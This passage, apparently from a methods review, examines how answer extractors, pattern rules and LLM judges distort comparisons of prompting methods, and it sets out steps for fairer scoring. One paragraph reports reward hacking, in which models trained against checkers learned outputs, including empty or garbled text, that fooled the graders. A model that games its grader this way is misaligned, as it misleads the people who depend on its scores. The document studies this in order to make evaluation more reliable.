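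That benefit depends on the software, however. The trained models that scored 0% under simple-evals would be useless to a program that reads only an "Answer:" line, unless a prompt could make them write one. A user may also get the same benefit without training, by changing the prompt or the extractor. The 32B base model put nearly all its answers in a box when the prompt asked it to.

A model can achieve format gain by giving the same answers in a different place, so format gain is not evidence of better reasoning. To support a claim of better reasoning, the trained model must answer more questions correctly than the original model when the scorer can extract both models' answers equally well. Chandak and colleagues similarly argue that adapting to an evaluation format is not the new reasoning ability that researchers hope for.

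Training can also raise a score by making a model more likely to reach a clear answer, which would help a human reader as well as a program. In an early pilot for *Same Answer, New Box*, a different prompt led Qwen2.5-Math-7B to give no readable answer in 45% of its responses to MMLU questions. Training reduced this to 24%. The score from the fixed extractor rose by 12.4 points, but the accuracy of the readable answers barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%.

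## Using language models to read and judge answers

Patterns and string tests depend on how an answer is worded, so many researchers now have a language model read the responses instead. This prevents many of the errors described so far but introduces new ones, which can affect one prompting method more than another.

### Three designs

Suppose the gold answer is "Canberra" and the tested model writes "Many people think of Sydney, but parliament sits in Canberra, so that's the capital." A language model can help score this response in three ways.

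- A model extractor receives the question and the response, and often a list of options. It copies out the final answer, "Canberra", or reports that there is none. An ordinary matching test then compares the copy with the gold answer, which the extractor never sees.
- In answer regeneration, the harness sends the tested model its own response and asks for the final answer alone. The model writes "Canberra", and a matching test follows as before.
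- An LLM judge receives the question, the response and the gold answer together, and replies that the response is correct or incorrect.

An extractor model only finds the answer in a response, so the matching test can still reject a correct answer. A judge model also does the matching, but it is given the gold answer, so if that answer is Canberra, it may accept a response that mentions Canberra without choosing it.

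### A trained extractor

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models to extract answers, using 26,900 responses labelled with the intended answer, and tested the models on 4,482 responses to new sets of questions. Extraction accuracy is the share of responses from which a method extracted the same answer as human readers did. Judgement accuracy is the share of responses that were graded correctly.

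| Method | Extraction accuracy | Judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass, patterns | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| lm-evaluation-harness, patterns | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4, as extractor and as judge | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The OpenCompass figures cover only option letters and mathematics. On those questions, the smaller xFinder extracted 94.0% of answers correctly, so its lead doesn't depend on the mix of questions. The tested models and GPT-4 are now old, and a current general model would probably do much better than GPT-4 did.

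Judgement accuracy is higher than extraction accuracy because a misread answer can still be marked correctly. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the correct answer was C, and the model rejected A before settling on D. OpenCompass extracted A instead of D, but the score of zero was still right because both answers were wrong.

When an extractor misreads a wrong answer, it can still correctly mark the response as wrong, but this happens less often with better models because they give fewer wrong answers. Suppose an extractor misreads a quarter of responses and never hits the gold answer by accident. Then 10% of its marks will be wrong for a model that is right 40% of the time, and 22.5% for a model that is right 90% of the time. Judgement accuracy measured on weak models can therefore overstate accuracy on strong ones.

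### Asking the model to restate its answer

In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested answer regeneration on five reasoning models, which write long deliberations before they answer. The researchers gave each model the original prompt and its own response, added "Answer:", and switched off its reasoning mode. For multiple-choice questions, the harness then compared the probabilities of the options. For other questions, it read the short text the model generated after "Answer:".

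They also scored the same responses with five sets of patterns. This table compares regeneration on MMLU with the best set for each model:

| Model | Best patterns | Regeneration | Responses with unfinished reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 6.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 6.7% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 6.8% |

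Regeneration ranks Qwen3-32B above Qwen3-14B. Jo and colleagues count this in its favour because larger models in a family usually do better. This is weak evidence, since choosing a scoring rule because it gives the expected ranking could hide a real exception. They also read 300 responses on which patterns and regeneration gave different results, and regeneration matched the human reading far more often. This check is more convincing, although its results exclude responses that gave no definite answer.

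Regeneration is hardest to justify for unfinished responses. Comparing option probabilities always yields an option, so a response that broke off without an answer gets at least a guess. The patterns already marked 37.1% of Qwen3-32B's unfinished responses correct, so the other unfinished responses could account for at most 1.8 points of its 5-point gain. For each of the other four models, unfinished responses could account for the whole gain.

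The model that restates the answer may also solve the question again. When Qwen3-8B restated the answers in R1-Llama-8B's responses, the score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. Qwen3-8B may have read the answers more accurately, but it may also have corrected some wrong ones. Restating does seem to be mostly reading, because a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters reached 86.9% when it restated Qwen3-32B's answers, far more than such a small model could score by itself. But a few extra points can still change which prompting method scores higher.

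Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps. This rules out help from a stronger model, but the tested model still gets another chance to answer.

### Losses from parsing and from matching

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, used a language model to find out where pattern-based scoring goes wrong. They collected responses from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, with prompts that asked for a last line beginning "Final answer:". They then had Nvidia's Nemotron-Super judge each response, with instructions to ignore the reasoning, compare the final answer with the gold answer by meaning, and use no outside knowledge. People checked 3,212 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them.

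A parsing loss means the pattern found no answer. A matching loss means it found some text but the matching test graded it incorrectly. The table shows both in percentage points, along with the average change in a model's rank among the 36.

| Model and task | Total loss | Parsing | Matching | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 | 13.3 places lower |
| Llama-3 70B, questions on a passage | 18.4 | 0.1 | 18.3 | 6.5 places higher |
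| Gemma-3 27B, questions on a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 2.1 places lower |
| Qwen3-32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 | 17.6 places lower |

Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on passages but rose in the ranking because other models lost more. Gemma-3 27B followed the format on every passage question but still lost 28.7 points, apparently because it wrote too much after "Final answer:".

The split also shows the limits of a common compromise, in which a model reads only the responses that the patterns can't parse. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with their own small judge and compared each method's marks with Nemotron's:

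| Task | Patterns | Patterns, with the judge as fallback | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Questions on a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The fallback fixes few errors because most of them arise after the pattern has found some text.

The small judge has 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the response and the gold answer as input, and outputs the probability that the response is correct instead of generating text. A response counts as correct if this probability is above 0.5. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained the judge on about a million verdicts from Nemotron, which took around 20 hours of computing on graphics processors.

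The percentages measure agreement with Nemotron, which is itself sometimes wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate agreement with people as

A_human = (2ρ − 1)·A_Nemotron + (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the 97.5% agreement between Nemotron and people. The 97.7% for multiple choice then becomes 95.3%.

On CoQA and DROP, two passage benchmarks that were not in its training data, the small judge agreed with Nemotron on 88.2% of responses. Gemma-3 12B, a general model used as a judge without extra training, reached 90.0% and 92.5%. Small models, however, need the training. Without it, Qwen3-0.6B agreed with Nemotron on only 50.2% of MMLU responses, little better than chance.

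### Sensitivity to prompt wording

Many studies have found that rewording a prompt changes a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of that change comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers by the usual automatic rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores under each pair of templates. A correlation of 1 means both templates rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

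| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA, four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond, four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA, four models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH, seven models | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Under the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so the 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.

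Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. Their results support this for average scores but are weaker evidence about answer extraction than they seem. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual scoring compared the probabilities of the options, so the model never wrote a response. The judge read written responses, so the improvement may come from letting the model write, from better reading, or from both. On MATH, the usual scoring extracted written answers and compared them as mathematical expressions, and it did as well as the judge, so a good extraction rule can evidently be enough.

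Prompt wording also changed more individual answers than the averages show. Human annotators read answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, the model was right under all templates or wrong under all of them for only 52% of the questions. For the rest, the result depended on the template, but these differences mostly cancelled out in the average.

### Missed answers and undeserved credit

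Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on responses from a strong open reasoning model, with GPT-4o labelling which were correct. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set of problems. One checker, tested on several models, rejected more correct answers from the stronger ones, which shrinks their measured lead over weaker models.

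A checker's precision, the share of its accepted answers that are correct, can make it seem to accept wrong answers less often than it does. Suppose a checker accepts 86% of correct answers and has a precision of 99%. If half of all answers are correct, it accepts 0.9% of the wrong ones. If 90% are correct, it accepts 7.8% of the wrong ones at the same precision. Researchers comparing methods therefore need to know what share of wrong answers the checker accepts, which they can't determine from precision alone.

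A combined checker used a model to review only the answers that the rules had rejected. It recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and its precision stayed above 98%. Like the judge in the Network-of-Thought comparison, the model could wrongly accept an answer the rules had rejected, but it could not correct cases where the rules had accepted a wrong answer.

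Judges also differ in which error they make more often. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 3,989 human-labelled responses to university-level science and mathematics questions. Models trained specifically as judges were the most accurate, reaching 96.5% in chemistry, but tended to reject correct answers in unusual forms. General models accepted more of these answers, but also more wrong ones. Switching between the two kinds of judge could therefore change which prompting method scores higher.

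### How model readers go wrong

An extractor may supply an answer that the response never gave. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model asked to choose where to get a grape listed every option, writing "The answer is winery / fruit stand / field / kitchen / food". Both the human annotators and xFinder marked this as having no valid answer. But xFinder almost never detected the contradiction when Molfese and colleagues made a response's final answer conflict with its reasoning.

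Judges can also solve the question themselves instead of reading the response, and then approve a response because its reasoning points to the right answer. One precaution is to withhold the question. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues retrained their small judge with only the response and the gold answer as input. Its accuracy stayed at 93.9% in mathematics and fell from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice. On questions about a passage, it fell by 5 points, presumably because a short phrase can be hard to assess without the question.

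Hedges and long responses cause errors that depend directly on the prompting method. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined 80 cases in which people and Nemotron disagreed, 33% were ambiguous responses, including some that gave more than the question asked for. Another 22% were long responses in which several valid intermediate answers caused Nemotron to make errors. Instructions often don't cover these cases. Hua and colleagues told their human annotators to give ambiguous answers zero, but their published sample prompt for the judge has no such rule, so the score for an answer like "1911 or 1912" is left to the judge.

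A model can also learn to write answers that fool the judge. Huang and colleagues used different checkers as the reward in reinforcement learning. Using a general model alongside the rules to check answers raised the trained model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. A checker they had trained for the task was more accurate on a fixed set of responses, but using it as the reward gave only 55.6%. During training, models could discover patterns that some checkers wrongly accepted. In separate tests, even empty characters or garbled text easily fooled checkers that write out their reasoning, while those that output only a verdict were much harder to fool.

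An ordinary benchmark run doesn't train the model against the judge, so this risk is smaller there. It returns if software tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the one a judge scores highest, because that prompt may be the one that best exploits the judge's mistakes.

The choice of judge can affect a score more than the choice of method. Jo and colleagues had several models judge Qwen3-32B's answers to TriviaQA questions using the same judging prompt. The score was 49.5% with Qwen3-14B as judge, 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B, and 3.1% with Qwen3-32B itself. A hand check of 100 responses found that the Qwen3-32B judge had rejected 43 of 51 correct answers. Another judge, xVerify, gave four of the five tested models 0.0%.

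A judge's reply is also text, so the harness has to extract "correct" or "incorrect" from it, and this can fail in the same ways as extracting an answer. A score of exactly zero suggests such a failure. Li and colleagues recorded zeros because some judges, limited to eight tokens, produced no valid verdict.

The choice of judge may hardly matter on easier material. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, six of the seven models' scores changed by 0.2 points or less, and the seventh by 0.8. But ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice test, so a judge has little to interpret. A provider may also update a judge without changing its name, and papers don't always identify the version clearly. The paper on KG-R1, for example, names two different versions. A researcher who compares a new method with last year's published score may therefore be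 comparing scores from two different judges, unless they can rescore the old responses.

### When a more accurate judge ranks methods wrongly

A judge can mark both methods more accurately than a string rule and still rank them in the wrong order. In an invented example, method A gives short answers and is right 70% of the time. Method B gives longer answers, often with alternatives, and is right 68% of the time.

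| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| String rule: correct answers credited | 85% | 85% |
| String rule: wrong answers credited | 0% | 0% |
| String rule: score | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| Judge: correct answers credited | 98% | 98% |
| Judge: wrong answers credited | 2% | 12% |
| Judge: score | 69.2% | 70.5% |

The string rule marks about 90% of each method's responses correctly. The judge correctly marks 98% of A's responses and 95% of B's, and its scores are closer to the true accuracies. But the string rule keeps A ahead because it makes the same errors with both methods, while the judge's leniency towards long answers adds 3.8 points to B's score and only 0.6 to A's.

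The judge is clearly better for reporting how often one model answers correctly, but the string rule happens to be better for comparing the two methods. Researchers could know this only by measuring the errors for each method. Long answers are harder to match, so in practice the string rule's error rate would probably also differ between the methods. Researchers therefore can't assume that either kind of scoring is fair.

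### Validating a judge

To validate a judge for a comparison, researchers need human labels for responses from every method:

1. Draw a random sample of responses from each method, using the same questions for all of them.
2. Remove the methods' names and shuffle the responses together.
3. Have at least two people mark each response as correct, wrong or undecided, without seeing the judge's verdict. They need written rules for hedges, units and partial names, and the judge's prompt should contain the same rules.
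4. For each method separately, count how many correct answers the judge rejected, and how many wrong or undecided ones it credited.

Annotators may recognise a method by its long reasoning even when its name is removed, so it helps if they don't know which method is new or what result the researchers expect. It also helps to measure how well the annotators agree with each other. If they often disagree, low agreement with the judge may mean that the task is unclear rather than that the judge is bad. In the study by Hua and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement on NarrativeQA was only 0.69 among people, and 0.67 between their majority verdict and the judge.

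A single agreement rate can hide important errors. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' websites with direct access to the models behind them. They scored both sets of responses with the same process, which used GPT-4o-mini to extract answers when pattern matching failed. Annotators reviewed 1,280 items and agreed with the process on 98.7%. On most benchmarks, however, they reviewed only items that the process had marked wrong or failed to read. This is an efficient way to find correct answers that were rejected, but it can't find wrong answers that received credit.

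The sample also has to contain enough wrong answers. If a method is right 70% of the time, 200 of its responses include about 60 wrong ones. Suppose the judge marks three of these, or 5%, as correct. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 14%, so false credit could be adding 0.5 to 4 points to the method's score. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a serious fault but too small to confirm a two-point lead.

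Researchers should decide how accurate the judge must be before they see its results. Tran set a threshold in advance, and containment stayed the main scorer when the judge missed it. If the judge's error rates differ between methods, changing its prompt may help. Researchers should then test the revised judge on a new sample, because a prompt written to fix the errors in one set of responses will look more accurate on that set than on others.

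## How to set up a fair comparison

Before comparing prompting methods, researchers have to decide how to score a correct answer in the wrong format. It is a real failure if software will read the output, but if the aim is to measure knowledge or reasoning, counting it as wrong adds noise to the score.

### Whether format failures should count

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose the strict option in *EverydayBench*. They gave AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or finding a studio to rent, which end in reports, tables or other files. A judge model scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, where 1 means the part is missing or largely unsatisfactory. If the output violates the required format, every part scores 0. An agent that does excellent research but breaks the format therefore scores lower than one that submits poor work in the right format.

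That is harsh but defensible when somebody needs to use the files. It also detects a real weakness, since missing or badly formatted files were one of the two main reasons the cheaper agents lost more points than the others. But readers can't tell from a zero whether the research was any good.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, separate the two questions. Their models read a mystery story, pick out the sentences with the key clues and name the characters involved in the case. Zou and Xu base their findings on the 67 of 70 runs whose content they could score. In the second story, the models chose the same wrong set of characters in 31 of the 37 scorable runs. Including the three unscorable runs would lower that share from 84% to 78%, even though those runs don't show which characters the models suspected.

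*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) makes the best case for counting format failures as wrong answers, even in a test of ability. It tested models in English and Korean with the same instruction to put the answer in \boxed{}. For the small model Gemma-3-4B-It, extraction failed on 13.33% of the English responses and 97.99% of the Korean ones. The paper counts these failures as wrong because following an instruction is part of a model's ability in a language.

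This argument is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure general competence in Korean, but a score based on 2% of the responses is nearly worthless as a measure of knowledge of history or science. The paper's follow-up is more persuasive. It improved the Korean extraction and found that the responses that still failed contained no valid answer, only irrelevant explanations, repeated options or blank output.

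Researchers can also use separate prompts to measure accuracy and whether models keep to the allowed answers. *Augur* (2026) describes an app that predicts reactions to product and policy changes by having a model choose one of five actions. With a generic prompt, models often replied with actions that weren't on the list, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B scored 0%. With the app's own prompt, the same model scored 73%. The paper takes its headline scores from the app's prompt and uses the generic one only to test whether models keep to the list. The 73% represents only eight correct answers out of 11, but a change from zero to eight is unlikely to be chance.

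For most comparisons of prompting methods, it makes sense to report a content score alongside a strict score, and to base any claim about reasoning on the content score.

### The steps

Since a shared scoring rule isn't enough to make the errors equal, a fuller procedure would be:

1. Ask for the same final-answer format with every method.
2. Fix the scoring rule before seeing any results, including what happens to unread responses.
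3. Apply the rule without knowing which method produced a response.
4. Check the rule against human labels for each method.
5. Report the extraction rate for each method.
6. Re-score the stored responses with a second extractor.
7. Rerun the baselines instead of copying their scores.
8. Release the responses.

### Matching the prompts

A shared format gives the extractor the same task for every method, but the rest of the prompt also has to match, apart from the part under test. Canedo had to retract an early result because its two prompts differed in more than the facts supplied. The prompt with facts told the model to use only those facts and to answer in a fixed structure, while the prompt without facts contained neither instruction. On questions that needed four linked facts, supplying the facts seemed to lower F1 by 0.338. When both prompts contained the same instructions, supplying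 the facts raised F1 by 0.147, although with 12 such questions that gain could be chance.

The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use the provided facts looks pointless when there are none. But without those facts, a model that may not use its own knowledge will refuse to answer questions it would often get right if it could use that knowledge.

Researchers also need to check that the model is using the method they asked for. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measures how much models gain from step-by-step reasoning over two baselines, one that requests a direct answer and one that forces it. When a direct answer is only requested, models sometimes reason at length anyway, which makes the gain from reasoning look smaller.

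Under strict scoring, changing the baseline reversed the order of the gains for 83 pairs of models on GSM8K and 68 pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, the long answers alone were enough to reverse 58 pairs, and the short answers alone 12. Short answers had the larger effect on BIG-Bench Hard, where they reversed 45 pairs and long answers reversed 27. The short answers there often lacked the answer box, so formatting probably caused part of that reordering.

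### Fixing the rule and hiding the method

Researchers who choose an extractor after seeing the scores can nearly always find a good reason for the one that favours their own method. Jhang (2026) avoided this in *Hearsay or Fact?*, a study of how models revise probabilities, by fixing the hypotheses and the rules for missing data before the formal runs.

A fair comparison requires fixing other evaluation choices as well as the extractor. *MARO* (2026), on question answering over Korean policy reports, varied six choices on the same saved outputs to see how each affected a comparison of two systems. These choices included which repeated runs to use, which questions to score, what to show the judge, and whether to treat a hedge differently from a refusal.

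A rule written without looking at any responses will miss formats that nobody expected. It is therefore best to develop the rule on pilot questions from outside the test set, then freeze it. If a fault still turns up in the main run, the paper should report the scores with both the original and the corrected rule.

Hiding the method from a program only requires running the same code on every response, but people and LLM judges can recognise a method from what they read. *MARO* includes a choice between showing the judge a record of how the system reached its answer, which is likely to reveal the method, and showing it only the answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, the language models that checked the extractor saw the question, the options and one response, but not the name of the tested model, the gold answer or the extractor's result. Because gpt-oss-120b was their main judge, Pagadala and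 colleagues also had a different model judge its responses.

### Checking errors and extraction rates for each method

Like LLM judges, pattern-based rules need to be checked against human labels separately for each method. A more trusted grader can sometimes replace the human labels. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) compares ways of helping models write database queries. For two of them, CONTRACT and MANUAL, it could check its own scorer against the benchmark's official grading. Its scorer passed 19 answers that the official grading failed, and made no errors in the other direction. On the hard questions, this leniency added 5.7 points to CONTRACT's score and 3.0 points to MANUAL's. Because the leniency was unequal, it shifted the gap between the methods by 2.7 points.

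The paper had no official grades for its other methods, so it estimated their errors with an automatic warning flag. By that estimate, CONTRACT was the least affected method with all four models, supposedly because its prompt states an answer format while the other methods use an improvised one. This seems to conflict with the official grades, in which CONTRACT was affected more than MANUAL. The official grades deserve more weight because the flag was right in only 19 of 33 cases.

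Extraction rates are easier to obtain because nobody has to label anything. Papers report them under various names. *Orca 2* (2023), on training small models to reason, uses "format-OK", and *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), on synthetic training data, uses "Valid Answer Rate".

A case from Taiwan shows why readers need these rates. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a public leaderboard that instructed models to put their answers in \boxed{}. Until October 14, 2026, its scorer took the answer from the box if there was one and otherwise searched the text for an option letter. The second rule was more lenient, and it applied only when a model ignored the instruction. One model that used the box on 6% of the examination questions ranked two places above a model that used it on 95%, and another that used it on 32% ranked six places above the 95% model.

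Fallbacks aren't always bad. The combined rule that Da and colleagues used for GSM8K worked well because its fallback was rarely wrong on the responses that reached it. The Taiwanese fallback accepted any option letter as a last resort, so it could credit a model for a letter that wasn't its answer. The leaderboard now counts unboxed answers as wrong and publishes the share of readable responses beside each accuracy.

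A study's average extraction rate can hide large differences between conditions. In the experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, 1.1% of 26,665 responses were technical failures, such as responses that reached the length limit without an answer. For Qwen3.5, the rate was 11.0% when the prompt contained no evidence and 0.4% when it contained all the evidence. Leaving out the failures would therefore have removed a much larger share of responses from the no-evidence condition.

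It also helps to report why a response has no readable answer. Pagadala and colleagues separate technical failures from abstentions, such as "cannot be determined", and from responses that give no single answer. A higher length limit may fix some of the failures, and a better extractor may find an answer in some of the rest. Changing the extractor should not change which responses count as abstentions.

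### Scoring the same responses twice

A second extractor takes almost no compute and can reveal a fault in minutes. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents a software package for evaluations, had three models label the sentiment of 100 sentences. Without an extraction step, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93%, Qwen2.5-14B 90% and Llama-2-13B 58%. With a pattern that picked out the label, Llama-2-13B became competitive, and the remaining differences between the models were not statistically significant.

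*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, one of the GSM8K studies described earlier, made two checks before applying the second rule to its 6,714 stored responses. It confirmed that the responses had not changed and that the original rule still gave each one the same mark. Without those checks, a difference between the two sets of scores could come from a damaged file or a new version of the code.

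If the methods rank in the same order under both extractors, the ranking is more likely to be right, but it isn't certain, because both extractors may miss the same answers. If the order differs, researchers should read the responses that the two extractors scored differently.

Re-scoring can also help when the prompts have changed along with the scoring. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, calculates four scores for each model:

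| Prompts and settings | Scoring rule |
|---|---|
| Original | Original |
| Original | Fixed pattern |
| Standardised | Fixed pattern |
| Standardised | LLM judge |

Only the scoring changes between the first and second rows, so any difference comes from the scoring. Between the second and third rows, the responses change and the scoring stays the same. The last step changes the scoring again. The judge doesn't score the original responses, so this design can't show whether the judge's and the pattern's scores would have differed by the same amount on those responses.

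### Rerunning the baselines

Copied scores can distort a comparison, as the knowledge-graph papers showed. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), which studies changes to the order in which a model runs its layers, reran its baselines. Wherever a new score was comparable with the published one, it printed the difference next to the new score, so readers can see whether the baseline did worse in the rerun.

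A rerun also requires choices, such as whether to use the chat template, the markers that chat models expect around each message. That paper left the template out because it lowered accuracy for all six models in a test on 200 questions, although the earlier study's code had used one for three of its four models. Choosing the setting in which the baselines do best is a sensible precaution, since a weak baseline makes any new method look better. But a template can also change how a model writes its answer, so researchers should compare the extraction rates under both settings before concluding that one makes the model more accurate.

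### Canedo's 2×2 design

Sometimes the tested instruction and the output format come as a package, as in Canedo's strict prompt. Canedo proposes, but did not run, an experiment with four prompts that would vary the restriction to the provided facts and the required list of evidence separately. The "Answer:" line can stay in all four, so that the same parser can read them. The scores in this table are invented:

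| | No evidence list | Evidence list |
|---|---|---|
| Model may use its own knowledge | 62% | 58% |
| Model may use only the provided facts | 60% | 52% |

A researcher who tested only the top-left and bottom-right prompts would find a loss of 10 points and would probably blame the restriction. Testing all four prompts shows that the restriction lowers the score by 2 points without the evidence list and by 6 with it, an average of 4. The evidence list lowers the score by 4 points without the restriction and by 8 with it, an average of 6, so it accounts for more than half of the loss.

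The restriction does more harm when the model also has to list evidence, so neither 2 nor 6 measures its harm in general. Researchers need many more questions to establish that such a difference is real, because its standard error is twice that of the average effect.

Asking for the same format doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. A restricted model might write "The facts do not say" and leave out the "Answer:" line, so the scorer still needs testing on both formats.

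### Comparing only the questions that every method completed

When methods fail on different questions, some researchers compare them only on the questions for which every method produced a usable answer, called the common complete set. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) used three approaches to extract data from 90 scientific papers, with six models. The simplest approach, a direct request, scored highest with all six models, but with only four when the comparison was limited to papers that all three approaches had processed. Its lead with the other two models had come partly from differences in which papers each approach was scored on.

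The common set is safest if researchers choose it before the run. Jhang compared a Qwen3 model running locally with one hosted by a provider, using 120 sentence pairs that both had received by design. New information moved the models' probabilities by almost the same amount, 18.90 and 18.72 points. However, using only the shared pairs made the sample smaller. The local model reacted less to new information that began "Someone said that", an effect that was significant on all 240 pairs but not on the shared 120.

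If failures determine which questions are compared, the set will usually contain too many easy ones. Canedo ran into a similar problem when testing how many facts to put in a prompt. The software skipped a question if its set of facts was smaller than the test required, so the three conditions covered 125, 105 and 77 questions. With the shortest prompts, the models scored 0.591 on all 125 questions and 0.752 on the 77 that every condition shared. The other two conditions scored 0.737 and 0.730 on those 77, with no significant differences among the three. That comparison is fair, but none of the 77 questions needed more than three linked facts, so it can't show what happens on harder ones.

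Comparing prompting methods only on the common set, the questions for which every method gave a readable answer, can hide important differences between them. If one method runs out of space on half of the hard questions, the common set excludes those questions for its competitors too. A better main score includes every question and counts an unreadable response as wrong. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about changing systems, does this. The score on the common set can be reported as an additional check.

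### Bounds for unread responses

Researchers can also work out how much the unread responses could matter. If a rule credits C of N responses and can't read U of them, the true accuracy lies between C/N and (C + U)/N, provided that the rule marks every response it reads correctly. Suppose two methods answer the same 500 questions:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Credited | 300 | 320 |
| Read and marked wrong | 140 | 175 |
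| Unread | 60 | 5 |
| Lowest possible accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 72% | 65% |

The ranges overlap, so these results don't determine which method is better. B leads by 4 points if unread responses are counted as wrong, but A leads 68.2% to 64.6% if they are left out. A is certainly more accurate than B on these questions if at least 26 of A's 60 unread responses are right, and certainly less accurate if no more than 19 are.

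The solution here is to read the 65 responses, which would take a person an hour or two. With ten times as many questions, a random sample would often be enough. If 60 out of 100 sampled responses from A were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 69%, well above the 43% that A needs.

The bounds don't account for chance in which questions were chosen. With 500 questions, this alone gives each accuracy a margin of error of about 4 points, so even if someone read every response, a small lead could disappear on a new set of questions. The bounds also don't account for false credit, and correcting for it would lower both ends of the range.

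### When the extractor matters little

If the rule correctly marks every response it can read, a method keeps its lead whenever that lead is larger than the other method's share of unread responses. With 15 unread responses instead of 60, method A could reach at most 315 correct answers, still fewer than B's 320.

The choice of extractor also has little effect when models write their answers in the same place under each method, as they did on free-form mathematics in *Same Answer, New Box*.

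Scores from different prompts can be safe to compare if no response needs the fallback. When the prompt contained no facts, the models Canedo tested scored 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts and 0.299 without that instruction. The fallback recovered no answers in either condition, so turning it off changed neither score.

High extraction rates alone don't show that a comparison is fair, because the matching test can still fail after an answer is extracted, as it often did with Gemma-3 27B's answers to passage questions.

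### What to publish

For each method, a paper should give the full prompt, the length limit, and the numbers of responses that the rule marked correct, marked wrong and failed to parse. Anyone can calculate the bounds above from these figures. The paper should also publish the extraction code or its exact patterns. In their study of chatbot websites, Wang and colleagues print the patterns in order, along with the prompt for the model that extracts the answers.

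The most useful data to release are the model's responses and their scores. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* provides a record for each response, showing whether the strict rule could extract an answer, whether the response was correct under each of the two rules, and why the model stopped writing. Other researchers can use such records to find which responses a result depends on.

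Without stored responses, even the original researchers can't apply a better extraction rule later. *zip2zip++* adopted a combined rule for its main GSM8K results but had to keep the older filter for one set of tests because it had not saved those outputs. Rerunning the models isn't always possible. Three of the six models that Canedo tested were available only under names that the provider can point to a newer version at any time.
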